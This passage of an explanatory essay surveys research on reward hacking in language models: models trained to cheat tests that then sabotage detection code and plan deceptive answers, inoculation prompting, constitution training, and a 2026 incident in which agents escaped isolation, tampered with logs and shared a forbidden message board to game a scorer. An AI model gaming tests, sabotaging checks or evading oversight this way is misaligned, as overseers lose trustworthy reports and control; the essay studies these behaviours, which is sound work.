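They started with a pretrained model and told it about several ways to cheat, either in documents added to its training text or in its instructions. One was to end the test program early so that it reports success. They then chose programming environments where these tricks worked, from those Anthropic had used to train its real models, and rewarded the model for passing the tests. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

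At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, it planned a deceptively harmless answer in its private reasoning about half the time. It also cooperated with people who described malicious plans. Ordinary training on human feedback made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

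The researchers then repeated the training and changed only the instructions, adding a line that said cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

The tests, the reward and the rewarded behaviour were the same in both cases, and only the meaning of the behaviour differed. In the text that models learn from, people who cheat against the rules often also lie and cover things up, while a person who exploits a loophole because someone asked her to is following instructions. A reward for cheating fits either character, much as a reward for returning tools fits either of two rules. The extra line makes the second character the better explanation, and the rest of the model's behaviour depends on which character training strengthens. Pretraining therefore affects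 what a reward teaches as well as which behaviours are available to reward.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a simpler explanation in a mathematical sketch. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time under ordinary instructions and 90% of the time when told that it may, and training raises either figure to 100%. Training then raises the rate by 90 percentage points under ordinary instructions, but by only 10 with permission. A smaller change leaves less to carry over to other situations. As this predicts, the paper found that instructions that draw out the bad behaviour more strongly leave less of it after training. The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction can draw out a behaviour only if the pretrained model understands the instruction.

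The protection is also fragile. A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), studied models trained to write insecure code, training that often makes a model behave badly in general. Models given such an instruction during training behaved well under normal conditions, but they had still learned the bad behaviour and tied it to a context. A prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought it back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

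### When cheating stays narrow

Other groups have found that cheating spreads less to other behaviour. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a model in the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The model scored 0% on the main test of general misbehaviour, but as training went on it increasingly deceived users about its use of tools, and did so more than a comparison model. A version of GPT-4o trained to hack also scored 0%, but a feature of its network linked to toxic characters became more active. This fits the idea that rewarding cheating strengthens a character, even when the effect is too weak to change most answers.

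Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether teaching a model good values beforehand would prevent the cheating itself. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on documents, examples and rewards based on a short constitution of five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained it with rewards in programming environments where it could cheat.

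To measure cheating, they used tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest program can't pass. On one set of these tasks, the reward raised the original model's cheating rate from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. About a quarter of the training rewarded them for following the constitution, but this didn't help, probably because that part consisted of conversations, while the cheating took place in code.

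Some of the values survived on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it uses words like "grateful". After the same training, the models with the constitution cheated about half as often as the original model. Other misbehaviour rose slightly, and severe misbehaviour stayed near zero.

This result may differ from Anthropic's because Anthropic's model had first read or been told about the tricks, perhaps in terms that marked them as cheating, while this one discovered them through reward. The size of the models and the choice of tasks could matter too, and nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. Changing the description of cheating doesn't always help. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Jose and Stastny in which documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not stop the wider misbehaviour once a model had learned to hack.

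In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests phrased as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with the constitution had reached only 60% by then but caught up after 120 steps.

Before 92% of their harmful answers, these models reasoned that the rule against causing harm didn't apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. So the constitution slowed the change a little, but the models then used its language to justify harmful answers.

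The experiment was deliberately extreme. Half of the requests in each step used the maths disguise, and every programming environment in the other experiment was open to cheating. A company's training would contain far fewer mistakes, but Baines and colleagues needed to change only 2% of their examples to reverse their clerk's motive.

### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models tried to influence their score by getting around the controls that isolated them from the internet and breaking into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

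The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents had searched Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass ExploitGym, the test they were taking. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) suggested an odder explanation. For that investigation, two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

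According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, the agents developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, shared an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, in the investigators' reconstruction, the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

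These agents treated the scorer as a research problem, whereas an agent that only repeated a learned trick would have submitted its cheat and stopped. Their behavior looks much more like following the grader. They also knew they were breaking the rules of ExploitGym, a particular task of the kind Shah had in mind. Khursheed and colleagues point out that the agents' reasoning noted that the attack was out of scope.

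But the incident can't show that reward training caused this behaviour, because nobody gave the same test to a copy of the model without that training. The agents may have been determined to solve the test as they understood it, without any interest in reward. The evidence also has gaps. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune reported in August, and according to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. The controlled experiments are better evidence about causes, but the incident shows how much effort capable agents may put into pursuing a score when they work for days with little supervision.

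### When most of the training is reward

In Shah's plan, pretraining would supply human concepts and reward would select among them. In 2025, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook, proposed a very different balance in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They predicted that the next agents would learn mostly from their own experience and so surpass people in many fields.

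A model that learns from human text starts with what people already know, and raters can reward only what they recognise as good. A rater might prefer a conventional exercise plan to an unusual one that works better, whereas a reward based on heart-rate measurements would not depend on the rater's opinion. Silver and Sutton listed many measurements that could serve as reward, including exam results, energy use, profit and health. They also argued that an agent could learn a wide range of skills by pursuing even one simple goal, if achieving it in a complicated world required those skills.

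To avoid a machine that pursued one measurement for ever, they sketched a system in which a neural network computes the reward and chooses which measurements to combine for each user. If someone wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep and number of steps. She says from time to time how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts the combination. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a great deal of independent learning. Silver suggested in an interview that such a system would correct itself, because if an agent making paperclips started to distress people, their distress would change its reward. He added that much research remained to be done.

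Byrnes agreed that powerful agents would probably learn in this way, but thought the plan for controlling them would fail. An agent can raise a person's step count by attaching her tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing her to exercise. It can improve her Spanish exam results by bribing the examiner. If her satisfaction is part of the reward, it can pressure her to say she is satisfied. Changing how these measures are combined doesn't help if every available combination rewards something terrible when an agent pursues it hard enough.

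An ordinary language model would probably not attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Byrnes's explanation is that pretraining turns what a model observes directly into what it does. If kind people in its training text apologise after a mistake, the model learns to write apologies. By contrast, when an agent that learns from experience sees Ahmed queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and it will join the queue only if it already wants some. In the same way, it can learn that people hate being deceived and treat this as a useful fact about people.

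Such an agent would have no reason to act on anything it knew about people unless its reward gave it one. Designers would have to put that reason into the reward function, which Shah had hoped to avoid.

Developers could correct the reward function whenever the agent misbehaves, as engineers do now. Byrnes expects this to work for a long time and then fail suddenly, once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Rewarding only short-term results would make such plans less attractive to the agent, but it would also give up the long-term planning that made these agents worth building.

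Designers could also have a pretrained language model judge the agent's behaviour against written principles. The reward function's code can then call a model that reads ordinary language, which weakens Byrnes's point in *Foom & Doom 2* that reward functions are written in code and not in ordinary language. He answers that any learned judge makes mistakes, and that a capable agent will find them. The evidence for this prediction about heavily trained agents is mixed so far. Anthropic and others have trained useful assistants with such judges, but only with limited reward training and strong pressure to stay close to human text.

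Another difficulty, Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* (2025), is that almost every reward function in use depends only on what an agent visibly does. A penalty for lying is then the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, and he expects an agent to learn to avoid getting caught. He thinks people are different because human brains also produce reward in response to thoughts, such as imagining a friend's disappointment. A reward for an AI system might likewise depend on what happens inside its network. *From Rebound to Remedy* describes a crude version, which estimates from a model's internal activity whether it is taking a shortcut and gives less credit for answers where it is. The method suppressed the test-rewriting, but a model might also learn to hide the internal signs of a shortcut. Byrnes says that no one, including him, has a reward function that would make a powerful agent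 safe.

Byrnes's argument applies most directly to agents that nobody has built. He wrote in April 2025 that language models owed nearly all their abilities to pretraining, and that their kindness was therefore some evidence of good behaviour in general. He also told a commenter that o3's dishonesty was probably a minor flaw that companies would soon correct. That now looks too hopeful. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it found the highest rate of cheating it had recorded for any public model in that test setup. Companies have also greatly expanded reward training since Byrnes wrote, so language models have moved some way towards the agents he worried about.

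### How much a signal has to get right

Shah's central claim about reward still holds. No successful assistant has needed a reward function that specifies everything people value, and work on inoculation prompting suggests that a model's understanding of a situation can limit the damage from a wrong reward.

But he compared reward to a loss function, and a model also learns the errors in its loss function. The reward signal has to correctly rank everything the system tries during training. If the office assistant only files papers or throws them away, the rater can judge its work from a photograph of the bin and the desk. Once the assistant starts hiding papers in a drawer, the rater has to check the drawer as well. A more inventive assistant may move the papers to a colleague's desk or send an old photograph, and the rater will need to know about those tricks too.
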